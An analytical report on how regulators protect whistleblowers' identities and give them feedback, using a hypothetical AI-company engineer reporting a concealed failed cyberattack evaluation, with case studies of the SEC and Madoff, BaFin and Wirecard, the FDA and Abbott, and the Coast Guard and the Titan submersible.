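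The NRC also warns workers that it may have to name them to deal with an overriding safety issue, pursue a wrongdoing investigation or support an enforcement hearing. A court or the agency's own judges may order it to name them, the Freedom of Information Act may require it, or Congress or another agency may need the name. Workers can also lose protection through their own conduct, such as telling a reporter about their report.

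In most of these cases, a senior official must approve disclosing the worker's identity, but in wrongdoing cases the investigators can decide alone. Staff must notify the worker, although the directive allows for cases in which they do so after releasing the name. Article 16 is stricter because it has fewer exceptions and normally requires that the worker be warned before disclosure.

A worker who will not talk on these terms can ask for *confidential source status*, which normally involves a written agreement. The NRC grants this status only when it needs the worker's information or special circumstances justify it. Staff may then write to the worker in plain envelopes and drive to meetings in rental cars. Even in a safety emergency, they cannot name the worker to the operator unless the worker agrees or the agency's commissioners resolve the matter. But the agency can give the name to the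 Justice Department without telling the worker if both are pursuing the same case. A court can also order disclosure.

### California's partial protection

LawAI criticizes California's external channels for lacking confidentiality requirements, but the whistleblower hotline has a temporary one. Section 1102.7, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, protects the caller's identity and the employer's name only "during the initial review". It does not define that review or require confidentiality after it ends, which is about when the employer first hears from an investigator and starts to wonder who made the report.

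The engineer in San Francisco wrote instead of calling, so she depends on SB 53's exemption from the public-records law, which allows officials to refuse if her employer requests her letter. But the exemption does not forbid them to mention her name to the company. It also does not cover the programmer who noticed the same empty slot and reported it under the general whistleblower statute, so he would have to rely on other exemptions, such as the one for investigation files.

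Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General's yearly summary may not compromise the employee's confidentiality, but the law protects companies' documents more carefully. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict developers' reports on their internal use of models to staff with "a specific need to know". SB 53 sets no similar limit on who in the Attorney General's office may read a whistleblower's report.

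If the company demands the engineer's name in court, the Attorney General can invoke a privilege in California's Evidence Code that covers people who report violations in confidence. A judge can override the privilege if the interests of justice outweigh the need for secrecy. So California law mostly permits officials to protect her identity during an investigation but seldom requires them to.

### How a question identifies its source

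An investigator who keeps the engineer's name out of every letter can still expose her as the whistleblower if the letters mention facts that few people knew.

Suppose the engineer learns that, in a June cyberattack evaluation, another of her company's models hacked well enough to exceed the limit in the company's framework. Managers kept the result quiet. Six people know: the engineer, three other testers, their manager and a director. About 60 people at the company work on evaluations.

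| What the investigator's letter mentions | People who could have supplied it |
|---|---|
| The company's evaluations this year | About 60 |
| A failed cyberattack evaluation in June | 6 |
| The model's score on its second attempt | 3 |
| The manager's message to the engineer about that score | 2 |

The last letter identifies her completely, because the manager is the other person and knows that he did not report himself.

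The company can combine such clues with its own records. Access logs may show who opened the results that week, and managers will remember who objected. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify people who use their anonymous internal channels, especially if few employees have access, and notes that nothing explicitly bars them from trying. If the engineer complained internally in July and a subpoena about the June evaluation arrived in August, her managers could probably identify her without the logs.

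Under Article 16, a German investigator would have to treat details that could identify the whistleblower as part of her identity, and get her consent or rely on an exception before using them. SB 53 has no such rule, so an engineer who reports to the Attorney General's office should tell it which facts only she and one or two others know.

### Three ways to ask about the June evaluation

The investigator could ask the company whether a model failed a cyberattack evaluation in June. This is the fastest method, and it makes it hard for the company to answer vaguely. It also reveals that one of six people probably talked. The manager and the director know they didn't, so they have four suspects, and a random guess has a one-in-four chance of identifying the engineer. Her three colleagues may suffer for something they did not do. A direct question makes sense if the danger is immediate, or if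 she understands and accepts the risk.

A broad document request would cover every evaluation since January, including failed and cancelled runs, for every model that staff have used, so it would not point to any particular result. If the Attorney General sent the same request to several developers, the company could not even tell that it had a whistleblower. But a broad request takes longer, because the company may object to the burden and then deliver thousands of pages, and employees would keep using the model in the meantime.

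The engineer's information remains useful because the investigator knows of one document that the company should hand over. If it is missing, the company has probably withheld evidence. Asking for it by name could expose the engineer, just as the direct question could, so the investigator should first demand the computing records for all evaluations. Those should show a run in June with no matching result, and the investigator can then cite the company's own records when asking about it.

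The third method is to hide the inquiry inside a routine inspection. The NRC's *Inspections to Review Allegations* (2002), which covered industrial and medical users of radioactive material, told inspectors to begin near the subject of the allegation, "but not too closely", and examine the wider area around it. They were to interview as many people connected with it as possible, individually if they could, and look for inconsistencies. If the company asked whether someone had made an allegation, inspectors were to say they could not discuss it. They were to leave the allegation out of their inspection reports.

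The NRC allowed inspectors to interview the whistleblower on site only if a routine inspection would have included that person anyway. At the AI company, an investigator might interview 20 of the 60 evaluation staff, including all six who know about the failed June evaluation, and ask them the same questions. Leaving the engineer out would look odd if the investigator interviewed everyone else on her team. But if a company lawyer sits in, the engineer may have to either describe the failed evaluation in front of the lawyer or withhold what she has already told the state.

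Agencies can conceal that a tip prompted an inspection only where inspections are routine. SB 53 creates no inspection programme, so a sudden visit from the Attorney General's staff would suggest a tip. The AI Office could provide some cover by sending every provider similar requests at regular intervals. At the NRC, the proposed cuts in inspection hours would leave fewer routine visits during which inspectors could look into an allegation without revealing it.

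For the June evaluation, California's best choice is probably to send the broad request to more than one developer. The direct question is better only if waiting several weeks for documents would put people in danger.

### The notebook that exposed an SEC source

Careless handling of evidence can reveal a whistleblower's identity despite all these precautions. In April 2012, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in *Source's Cover Blown by SEC* that the SEC had accidentally revealed a whistleblower's identity while investigating Pipeline Trading Systems, which ran a private stock-trading platform. During an interview, an SEC lawyer showed an executive a notebook in which the whistleblower had recorded trades, calls and meetings, and the executive recognised the handwriting.

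Despite the mistake, Pipeline settled with the SEC in October 2011 and paid a $1 million penalty. An agency can therefore expose a source and still win, so investigators have less reason to be careful than the source does. The lawyer could have asked about the same events using a typed summary, or without showing the executive anything. The engineer's screenshot of the test calendar could expose her in a similar way if it includes her user name.

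When the NRC learns that it has wrongly released a worker's identity, staff must notify him. If he had confidential source status, a senior official must also review what happened and make sure staff take steps to prevent a repeat. The agency cannot undo the disclosure, but once notified, the worker can prepare for his employer's reaction.

### Why a retaliation claim needs a name

The engineer may be able to keep her identity from the company while investigators examine the June evaluation, but not if she also asks them to examine her demotion. Investigators would then have to ask her managers why they demoted her, what they knew about her report, and how they treated colleagues with similar records. The company would also need to know which decision it was defending.

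For this reason, the NRC tells workers that it will disclose their identity to the employer if it investigates a retaliation claim, and it does not offer confidential source status for such claims. According to the NRC, the employer also learns the worker's name if the Department of Labor investigates.

If the Attorney General's office keeps the engineer's name secret, that can weaken a later retaliation claim, because a manager who never knew or suspected that she had reported anything cannot have demoted her for it. The company could argue that it knew nothing about the report and demoted her because it was unhappy with her work. She would need evidence that her managers had guessed, such as messages about who might have talked. Under SB 53, she must first show that her report contributed to the demotion. If she does, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would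 have demoted her anyway.

Her colleague in Berlin has less to prove at first. Once he shows that he made a report and suffered some harm at work, European Union rules presume retaliation, and the employer must justify what it did. He doesn't have to begin by proving that his managers knew about the report, though the employer may try to prove that they didn't.

Whistleblowers might prefer to keep their identities secret until the safety investigation finishes, but the deadline for a retaliation claim may come first. If the NRC needs eight months to check the generator records, the nuclear technician's 180 days to file a claim will run out about two months before it finishes. He must decide by then whether to file and reveal his identity or give up the claim.

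## Feedback to whistleblowers and its effect on later reporting

Knowing what the NRC had found so far could help the nuclear technician decide whether to file a retaliation claim. Feedback may also affect whether he, or a colleague who saw what happened to him, reports the next missed test.

### Why feedback might matter

Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, use a simple formula for someone deciding whether to report a problem to a public body:

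R = P × B − C

B is the benefit if the report succeeds, P is the chance that it will, and C is the cost of reporting. The person reports if R is positive. Suppose the engineer in San Francisco values a proper cyberattack test at 100 points and puts the risk to her career at 20. She will report if she thinks the chance of success is better than one in five. Laws against retaliation lower C, but someone who thinks P is close to zero still won't report.

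After each experience, people revise their estimate of how likely a report is to make a difference. If the Attorney General's office tells an engineer that her report led the company to run a test, her estimate should rise. If she hears nothing, she may assume that nothing happened, even if officials acted. But a letter admitting that they did nothing could also lower her estimate, so feedback can't replace action.

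Feedback also gives the whistleblower a chance to correct an agency's mistake. In October 2022, a former employee of a British financial firm reported the firm to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and said he had more evidence. The FCA never asked for it, and now accepts that this was a "missed opportunity", according to a decision by the Complaints Commissioner (2026), who independently reviews complaints about the regulator. The commissioner still rejected his complaint. The FCA had information from other sources and thought his evidence was unlikely to change its conclusions. The FCA has now offered to look at the evidence, more than three years after his report. If it had told him earlier what it was relying on, he could have pointed out what was missing.

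Supporters of feedback also hope that it will keep whistleblowers from going to the press. Fewer than 1% of whistleblowers go to the media, and only after trying internal or regulatory channels, according to Griffith University's *World's largest whistleblowing project throws weight behind reforms* (2019). The finding comes from Whistling While They Work, an Australian research project that drew on the experiences of 17,778 people in 46 organisations, according to the accounting magazine INTHEBLACK. This sequence is consistent with the theory that people turn to journalists when official channels disappoint them, but it does not show that better feedback would have stopped them. Because so few go to the media, feedback could prevent only a small number of these disclosures.

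### Acknowledgment, progress, outcome and reasons

An agency can tell a whistleblower that it has received her report, that staff are working on it, what they concluded, or why they reached that conclusion. A progress update helps her decide whether to wait or try another agency. She needs the outcome to know whether reporting changed anything, and the reasons to see where officials may have made mistakes.

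Most of the evidence concerns outcomes. Surveys of American federal employees cover whether they expect anyone to act, while the FCA's survey of its own whistleblowers also covers progress updates and complaints about missing explanations. None of these surveys separately measures the effect of an acknowledgment, which is the easiest message for agencies to send.

### Federal employees who expected no action

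In 2010, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' employment appeals, asked federal employees what would affect their decision whether to report wrongdoing if they saw it the next day. About 42,000 responded, 58% of those approached. The results appear in the Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). Of the respondents, 54% said the belief that nothing would be done to stop the wrongdoing would matter to some or a great extent, compared with 37% for fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal. The most common concern, at 74%, was whether they had enough proof.

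An earlier survey by the Board had a similar result. According to GAO, 69% of employees who knew of misconduct in 1983 did not report it, and the main reason, given by 53%, was the belief that nothing would be done to correct the problem.

The Board concluded that whether an agency would act mattered more to employees than fear of unpleasant consequences, but another question in the 2010 survey makes this less certain. The Board reported that 90% considered it important that somebody would correct the problem, while 62% considered protection from reprisal important. But the published answers about reprisal add up to only 77%, so the 62% figure is probably a mistake. The shares who called each factor "very important" were almost equal, at 57% for correction and 59% for protection. Employees may also find it easier to admit that they think reporting is useless than that they are afraid.

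The balance may have changed since then. The share of employees who perceived retaliation against whistleblowers rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016, then fell to 6.5% in 2021, according to Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023).

These employees were mostly thinking about their own organisations. Among those who had recently seen illegal or wasteful activity, a third told their immediate supervisor and only 5% told an inspector general. An AI engineer writing to a state Attorney General knows much less about the people who will read her report, so she has less information for estimating P. Feedback might therefore influence her more, but the survey did not test this.

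### The FCA's whistleblowers

The FCA's *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022* (2023) is closer to the engineer's situation because it covers people who had reported to an outside regulator. The FCA invited 68 recent whistleblowers to take part in January 2022, and 21 completed the survey. Thirteen had come to the FCA after their employer ignored an internal complaint.

Seventeen whistleblowers had accepted the FCA's offer of progress updates, and most did not find them reassuring. One complained that the updates "didn't say if the FCA was investigating or not". Eight of the nine who had received a final outcome were dissatisfied with it. Some expected a report on what the FCA had done, while others objected that the wrongdoers had faced "no real consequences". Overall, 15 were dissatisfied with how the FCA had handled their report, four were neutral and two were satisfied, according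 to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

Eight of the 21 whistleblowers said they were unlikely to report to the FCA again or definitely would not, according to Akin Gump's *The FCA Pledges to Improve Its Whistleblowing Framework*. Some cited the lack of information, and others believed the FCA had not investigated properly.

The FCA was partly right to see a "direct connection" between its limited feedback and whistleblowers' belief that it had not acted. About a third of the cases it had received and closed since January 2022 led to action, so some whistleblowers may have wrongly assumed that nothing happened. But in the year to March 2022, the FCA was unable to act directly on 60% of the cases it closed, so many people who suspected inaction would have been correct, and a fuller letter would have confirmed it.

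Before the reforms, FCA staff warned whistleblowers that they could not give "fully transparent feedback" when a case closed or say exactly how long a review would take, according to the FCA's reply to a freedom-of-information request. In September 2023, the FCA began a six-month pilot in which supervisors recorded how they had assessed and resolved certain cases. When one of these cases closed, staff put this information into a template letter for the whistleblower.

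The FCA asked the recipients of these letters for their views but has not published the answers. Its *Information on whistle-blowers* (2024) argues that releasing them would be likely to prejudice its regulatory work. In 2023 the FCA also promised to survey all whistleblowers when it closed their cases, but by September 2024 it had done no further survey of whistleblowers generally.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) extended its reform of feedback to whistleblowers. In *Strengthening trust*, Nicholls (2025), the FCA's whistleblowing manager, wrote that final letters now explained the outcome in more detail, within the limits of confidentiality law. She took the rise from 551 reports in the first half of 2024 to 596 in the first half of 2025 as a sign of growing confidence. In the year to March 2026, the total rose 22% to 1,375, and the FCA again pointed to public trust.

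More people may have reported for other reasons, such as more misconduct or greater awareness of the channel. The share of whistleblowers who leave their contact details is a better sign of trust, and it has barely changed. About a third stayed anonymous at the time of the 2022 survey, and 32% did in the latest year. When asked for any evaluation of its changes, the FCA (2026) replied with three documents, including Nicholls's article and a legal explanation for withholding details of its internal processes.

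### Whether people report again after a success

Sjoberg and colleagues studied records of actual reports rather than surveys of what people say they would do. The records covered 399,364 reports that 154,957 people made between 2007 and 2013 on FixMyStreet, a British website that sends reports of potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems to local councils.

The researchers excluded people who returned to the website to mark their own problem as fixed, because these people were already keen users and would have made the comparison misleading. They estimated that 18.2% of people whose problem somebody else had marked as fixed within 35 days would report again within a year, compared with 11.6% of people whose problem nobody had marked as fixed. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the date, the council and whether the person had attached a photo, a rough sign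 of enthusiasm.

The website emails people when somebody else marks their problem as fixed, so the study measures the combined effect of a repair and the news of it. It can't show whether an email explaining why the council would not fix a pothole would also lead people to report again. The researchers say they cannot establish cause and effect, and they found a smaller effect on the total number of reports a person sent over the year.

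A pothole report takes a few minutes and seldom puts anyone's job at risk. C is therefore close to zero in the formula, and a small rise in P can change somebody's mind, whereas the engineer might need far more convincing.

### AI company staff

AI insiders appear to start with very little trust in government. AIWI surveyed employees at leading AI companies and found that none were confident that government would understand or act on their concerns. The sample was probably small, given the unanimous result, and people worried about their employer may have been more willing to respond. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, cited the finding in an opinion piece arguing that SB 53 places too much of the burden on individual whistleblowers.

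Whistleblowers may doubt that an agency understood their report, and this doubt matters especially in AI. A federal employee who reports a fraudulent invoice can assume that the investigator understands invoices, but an engineer who reports a concern about a cyberattack test cannot assume the same about the test. A reply that describes her concern accurately would give her evidence that the agency understood it.

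Insiders may still want an official channel. One told AIWI in 2025 that a dedicated channel would be "extremely valuable" if employees could be certain they were allowed to use it. AIWI says it has since begun another anonymous survey, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. If AIWI asks people who have reported to the AI Office whether they got an answer, the results could show whether experience changes their expectations.

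### Why the effect is hard to measure

The FCA surveyed only people who had already reported, so its sample excluded those who kept quiet because they expected nothing to happen. Fewer than a third of those invited completed the survey, and the rest may have been angrier than the respondents or may have lost interest.

Satisfaction also depends heavily on the result. A whistleblower who believes he proved a fraud will probably dislike even an excellent letter explaining that the regulator disagrees. Among people whose reports led to action, better feedback may be a sign that the agency took more care with the whole case.

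An agency could separate these effects by choosing at random which whistleblowers receive a fuller letter. The FCA closed 1,252 cases in the year to March 2026. If 68% of those whistleblowers had left contact details, as in that year's new reports, it could have written to about 850 people. With 425 in each group, it would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share willing to report again. But if only 31% answered the survey, as in 2022, the difference would have to be about 17 percentage points for the FCA to have the same chance of detecting it. The FCA could avoid that problem by counting how many people in each group sent corrections or new evidence.

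### The regulators' case for silence

During an investigation, agencies have good reasons to tell whistleblowers little. Like the SEC, they may worry that publicity would damage the investigation or harm people who did nothing wrong. A whistleblower could also trade on the news. The FCA sometimes approaches firms indirectly to hide that a whistleblower prompted its questions, and a detailed update could undermine that effort.

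Most of these risks shrink once the agency has closed the case. Officials no longer need to surprise the company, unless they expect to reopen the case or have a related one under way. They may still want to hide methods they will use again. The FCA's *Annex B* argues for withholding details of its internal procedures because firms might use them to evade its supervision. That could justify leaving out how investigators found a document, but not whether they found a violation. If the result could still move a share price, the agency can wait to share it until the information is public or out of date.

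Confidentiality law still applies after a case closes. Section 348 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 restricts what the FCA may disclose about firms, including their answers to questions that a whistleblower's report prompted. An official can't reasonably risk breaking this rule to reassure a whistleblower. Disclosure is a crime unless one of the rule's limited exceptions applies, according to A&O Shearman's *The listener of last resort*.

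The FCA's *Information we can share* explains that section 348 does not cover information the FCA created itself, such as its opinion on whether a firm is complying with the rules. The FCA normally keeps investigations secret as a matter of policy, partly because announcing one can damage a firm's reputation. It could therefore change part of its practice without waiting for Parliament, provided that any opinion it shared did not reveal what the firm had told it.

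Fairness to the accused is a stronger reason for silence in some closed cases than in others. A cleared company loses little if the whistleblower learns that investigators found no violation. But a company could fairly object to a letter calling it guilty if it had quietly agreed to improve its procedures without admitting anything or having a chance to defend itself. In that case, the agency could write instead that it had raised the concern with the company and was satisfied with the changes.

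Despite the reforms, some whistleblowers still aren't told what came of their reports. A former employee who reported his firm to the FCA in 2023 could not find out "what action, if any" had followed. In a decision of 11 March 2026, the Complaints Commissioner accepted both section 348 and the FCA's own policy as grounds for refusing to tell him. The commissioner had seen the file and told him that the FCA's review was reasonable. This gives him some independent assurance, but he still can't tell whether the FCA misunderstood his evidence.

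Agencies can also show the public that reports lead to action. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, regularly highlights whistleblowers' role in its press releases. Tips prompt about 22% of OSHA's inspections. Such publicity may encourage a worker who has never reported anything, but it doesn't tell the engineer what happened to her own report.

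### Two letters to the engineer

Suppose the Attorney General's office closes the engineer's case because it believes that the company ran the cyberattack test under another name. It could send her this:

> Thank you for your report. We have carefully considered the information you provided and taken the steps we think appropriate. We cannot comment further and have closed the case.

The whistleblower learns almost nothing from the closing letter except that the case is over. The office could have sent the same letter after fining the company or without ever opening her attachments.

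A letter that answers each concern, as the NRC's closure letters do, would be more useful:

> You reported that staff began using the model before the company had run its cyberattack test. We looked for other tests that could have met the company's promise and concluded that one did. You also reported that a manager postponed the scheduled test. We agree that he did, but we do not think this broke the law, since the other test met the company's promise. If you believe we made a mistake, you can write to us within 30 days.

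The engineer can now reply that the only other test used an earlier version of the model, before the company trained it on hacking exercises. An official can check the version numbers in an afternoon. The letter does not quote the company's records or say who supplied them, but a strict confidentiality rule might require the office to remove the reference to another test. The office could still tell her which of her two concerns it had confirmed.

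The Merit Systems Protection Board gives managers similar advice. If a report turns out to be wrong, they should explain why, show that they took it seriously, and encourage the employee to come forward again. If the report was justified but privacy rules prevent them from giving details, they should at least say that they acted.

A specific letter takes longer to write. If each one took two extra hours, the FCA's 850 letters would take about 1,700 extra hours, roughly a year's work for one person. That seems manageable for a whistleblowing team that the FCA has put at 16 full-time staff. California would probably send far fewer letters.

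Giving reasons also lets whistleblowers dispute them. In another case, according to the Complaints Commissioner's decision of 10 March 2026, a whistleblower complained that the FCA had wrongly treated his report as an employment dispute. The FCA replied that employee relations and the performance plans he objected to were outside its remit. Such disputes take up staff time, but some will expose mistakes, and a whistleblower who learns that he has written to the wrong body can try another one.

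A detailed letter could also make a newspaper story more likely. If the Attorney General's office wrote to the engineer that her company had broken the law but that the office planned to do nothing, she would have an official document to show a journalist.

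## Credible warnings that regulators failed to act on

A frank closing letter does little to help the engineer if officials misjudged her report or never opened it. Official inquiries have found such failures in four cases: Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, the German payments company Wirecard, an infant-formula factory run by Abbott, and the *Titan* submersible. In each case, someone gave an agency specific information months or years before the worst happened.

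Inquiries like these start from a disaster, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. They also examine the warning that proved right and leave out the many that officials rightly closed. A fairer test is whether the agency's conduct would have looked wrong to someone who didn't know the outcome. Losing a report would look wrong whatever the report contained, but disbelieving one might not.

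### Madoff and the checks that nobody finished

Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, told clients he was trading with their money when he was using new deposits to pay earlier investors, a fraud known as a Ponzi scheme. He confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general then searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. He told senators that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*).

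The most detailed warning about Bernard Madoff came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston who had tried to reproduce Madoff's results for his own employer. He sent versions of it to the SEC in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". For example, Madoff's returns were too steady to be real, and he claimed to trade more options than was realistic.

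Others noticed the same problems. A respected hedge fund manager questioned Madoff's options trades in 2003. In 2004, SEC examiners found emails at another firm that explained step by step why Madoff must be misrepresenting those trades. An anonymous investor wrote in 2005 that he had withdrawn more than $5 million, and in 2008 a "concerned citizen" wrote that Madoff kept two sets of records.

The SEC responded to some of these warnings with three examinations and two investigations. Staff came close several times to confirming with an independent third party whether Madoff was trading at all, but they never did.

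| Inquiry | Outside source | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of share holdings | Got its records from Madoff instead of from the company |
| First of two parallel examinations, 2004–05 | NASD, then the brokers' self-regulator | Drafted a request for trading data but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
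| Second parallel examination | The institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that it had no activity in his account for the period, and did not follow up |
| Investigation opened in 2006 | NASD again | Learned that he held no options on the date in question, and took no further steps |
| Same investigation | European firms on the other side of his supposed trades | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

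Kotz concluded that the checks begun in the 2006 investigation would have exposed the fraud if staff had finished any of them. According to the ABA Journal, Madoff gave the SEC his account number at the Depository Trust Company that year and assumed that staff would call the company on Monday and catch him, but they never called.

Kotz mostly blamed inexperience and poor planning. The parallel examinations focused on front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of his clients' orders. Neither team knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it. The later investigators spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They caught him in contradictions but accepted his explanations, and they turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. Kotz found no sign that personal or financial ties to the Madoff family had influenced the work.

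Little of this criticism depends on hindsight. Private firms considering an investment with Madoff saw the same red flags at the time and stayed away, even though they had no power to demand documents. In 2004, the SEC's own examiners wrote of "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all".

The examinations also did harm, because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors. A law that only required the SEC to investigate would not have helped, since the agency investigated several times. Kotz's draft recommendations were more specific. He wanted someone experienced in the subject to review a tip before the agency dropped it, and staff to interview the source of any credible complaint in depth. When a tip alleged fraud, he wanted examiners to verify a sample of trades or balances with outside parties. He also wanted a record of who decided not to act and why, which the SEC's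 current tips database provides. Congress created the award programme in 2010.

### Wirecard and the investigation of its critics

Wirecard processed card payments and belonged to the DAX, the index of Germany's leading listed companies. On 22 June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in trust accounts probably did not exist. Three days later it filed for insolvency.

At the time, Germany checked companies' accounts in two stages. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), examined them first. BaFin, the federal financial regulator, could ask FREP to examine a company, and could take over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, reviewed how both had performed and published *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), which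 includes a detailed timeline of the warnings.

The *Financial Times* began questioning Wirecard's accounts in April 2015. In September 2016 a whistleblower told FREP, which was examining the 2014 accounts, about problems with the sums Wirecard owed and was owed in its card business. FREP closed the examination that December and found no errors. ESMA thought FREP should have looked harder at the allegations.

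In early 2019 the newspaper reported forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore business. An anonymous whistleblower sent BaFin a preliminary report on the contracts by Rajah & Tann, a law firm that had investigated for Wirecard. On 15 February BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's half-year accounts. BaFin was also pursuing Wirecard's critics. It opened an investigation into market manipulation on 1 February, and on 18 February it banned new short positions (bets that a share price will fall) for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against market participants and two journalists.

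BaFin had some reason to distrust the short sellers, who profit from bad news whether or not it is true. One firm that had attacked Wirecard in 2016 had never published research before. But BaFin could not tell from their motives whether the money existed. In March 2019 the *Financial Times* questioned the revenue from partner companies that handled payments where Wirecard had no licence. FREP did not extend its examination to that business until October.

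FREP also misread BaFin's action. Because BaFin was investigating market abuse and had gone to the prosecutors, FREP thought BaFin might have no indications of wrongdoing by Wirecard. BaFin called this a misunderstanding. One conversation could have cleared it up, but secrecy rules made the two bodies wary of discussing cases.

Those rules also delayed the whistleblower's document. BaFin could pass a whistleblower's information to FREP only with that person's consent, and it didn't have it. FREP finally received the law firm's report in mid-2019, from Wirecard. ESMA raised the possibility that BaFin could have shared it without consent, since the sender was anonymous and FREP had its own duty of confidentiality. An AI agency that promises to share nothing without consent could face the same delay, so it should ask for consent, or at least agree with the whistleblower on what it may share,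 when the report arrives.

Here, too, outsiders had the evidence. *Financial Times* reporters visited the offices of Wirecard's partners in the Philippines and Dubai and found them tiny or missing. Of one partner's 34 supposed customers, 15 told the newspaper they had never heard of it. FREP waited while the accounting firm KPMG investigated for Wirecard, but KPMG could not get the trustees' bank statements. Banks exposed the fraud in June 2020 when they told Wirecard's auditor, EY, that the confirmations of Wirecard's balances were forged. FREP had a better excuse than the SEC for not asking outsiders sooner, because ESMA doubted that either German body had enough power to demand information from auditors and other third parties.

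ESMA acknowledged the risk of hindsight bias, and its reviewers challenged one another about it. ESMA also had a stake in how the 2019 short-selling ban was judged, because it had issued a positive opinion on the ban that year. Its review focused on the supervision of accounts and mostly left out short selling.

A committee of inquiry in Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, examined the ban in more depth from October 2020 to June 2021. It heard that Munich prosecutors had passed BaFin a claim that journalists were demanding money from Wirecard, and that the claim had come from Wirecard's side. Prosecutors had already dropped the case against the two *Financial Times* journalists in September 2020.

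BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, lost his job in early 2021. A law passed that year ended the two-stage system, and BaFin took sole charge of examining accounts in January 2022. The law also restricted share trading by BaFin's staff, after ESMA had found that some members of the market-abuse team traded securities related to Wirecard.

### The email about Abbott's formula factory

In February 2021, the FDA received an emailed whistleblower complaint about Abbott's infant formula factory in Sturgis, Michigan. An FDA employee "inadvertently archived" the email, according to CBS News' *FDA "inadvertently archived" complaint about Abbott infant formula plant, audit says*. It resurfaced in June 2022 because a reporter asked for it.

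The same person complained again in October 2021, according to The Hill's *FDA took 15 months to act on infant formula whistleblower complaint*. This time staff read the complaint, but the FDA's senior leaders didn't learn of it for nearly four months. The inspection began 102 days after the complaint arrived. Meanwhile, the FDA heard of two infants who had fallen ill with cronobacter, a dangerous bacterium, after consuming formula from the factory. One of them died. Inspectors found a leaky roof, unsanitary conditions and several strains of the bacterium. In February 2022 the FDA warned parents about the formula, and Abbott recalled products and stopped production, which contributed to a national shortage.

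The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) traced these delays to missing procedures. According to its report, *The Food and Drug Administration’s Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved*, the FDA had not properly assigned responsibility for whistleblower complaints and had no deadline for starting even a "mission-critical" inspection. Under the NRC's directive, a senior manager would normally have chaired a meeting about the complaint within 30 days.

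A faster inspection might not have saved the infant who died. Samples of the formula tested negative for cronobacter, so the link to the factory is unproven. But the criticism of the FDA doesn't depend on that link, because an agency should not lose a complaint about a baby-food factory even if the factory turns out to be clean.

The FDA agreed with all nine of the inspector general's recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that the agency had already admitted in its own 2022 review that delays in processing a complaint and factory samples had slowed its response, and that it set up a group of investigators for critical foods. By April 2026 the inspector general had closed eight recommendations. The ninth, on procedures for ordering a formula recall, was still open that summer.

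Among the completed changes, senior leaders now get regular reports on open whistleblower complaints, and the FDA has trained more staff to monitor the inbox for complaints from OSHA, the workplace safety agency. The inspector general closed the second recommendation in April 2025, almost three years after the lost email turned up.

### Lochridge's complaint about the *Titan*

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, planned to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Its director of marine operations inspected the vessel and reported on 18 January 2018 that 26 components needed correction or further attention. He also argued for more tests of the hull, and OceanGate fired him five days after his report.

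The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) on the later disaster describes these events without naming him. He was David Lochridge, whose public testimony is on the Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page.

On 6 February 2018 Lochridge complained to OSHA under the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids employers from punishing seafarers for reporting safety problems. OSHA had to decide whether OceanGate had fired him unlawfully. The Coast Guard had the expertise in vessels, so on 26 February an OSHA investigator emailed a Coast Guard officer about the case.

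The officer had once handled such complaints as a side duty, but a successor had since taken over. He forwarded other OSHA emails to the successor, but a forensic search years later found that this one never reached the successor. The search found only one later trace of the case in the Coast Guard's email, an August 2019 message with two lists attached. The case was marked as open on one list and settled on the other, and the officer who received them took no action.

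OSHA's investigator had a large backlog and never began an investigation, even after both sides had sent their evidence. In June 2018 OceanGate sued Lochridge, partly for giving OSHA confidential information. The investigator recognised the suit as "a big red flag", because companies sometimes use lawsuits to intimidate people who complain to the government. On 12 December OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, took the hull down to 3,939 metres by himself. Lochridge withdrew his complaint the next day, citing the emotional toll and the lack of progress.

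The Marine Board called the episode a "missed opportunity" for early government intervention. It thought intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its *Titanic* plans.

That claim is rightly cautious. Lochridge had complained about the first hull, which cracked in 2019 and never reached the *Titanic*, but Rush and four others died in June 2023 in a second hull, built in 2021. A Coast Guard officer who had read the email might also have been unsure what he could do. The *Titan* had no registration or certificate, OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", and the Board found the rules for novel submersibles inadequate. Still, an officer could at least have asked how the company intended to carry passengers legally.

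The Coast Guard was also judging its own role in the failed hand-off. Its Board found that no negligence by Coast Guard personnel contributed to the disaster. That may be right, since the email never arrived, but an outside investigator might have asked why the system depended on one person's inbox.

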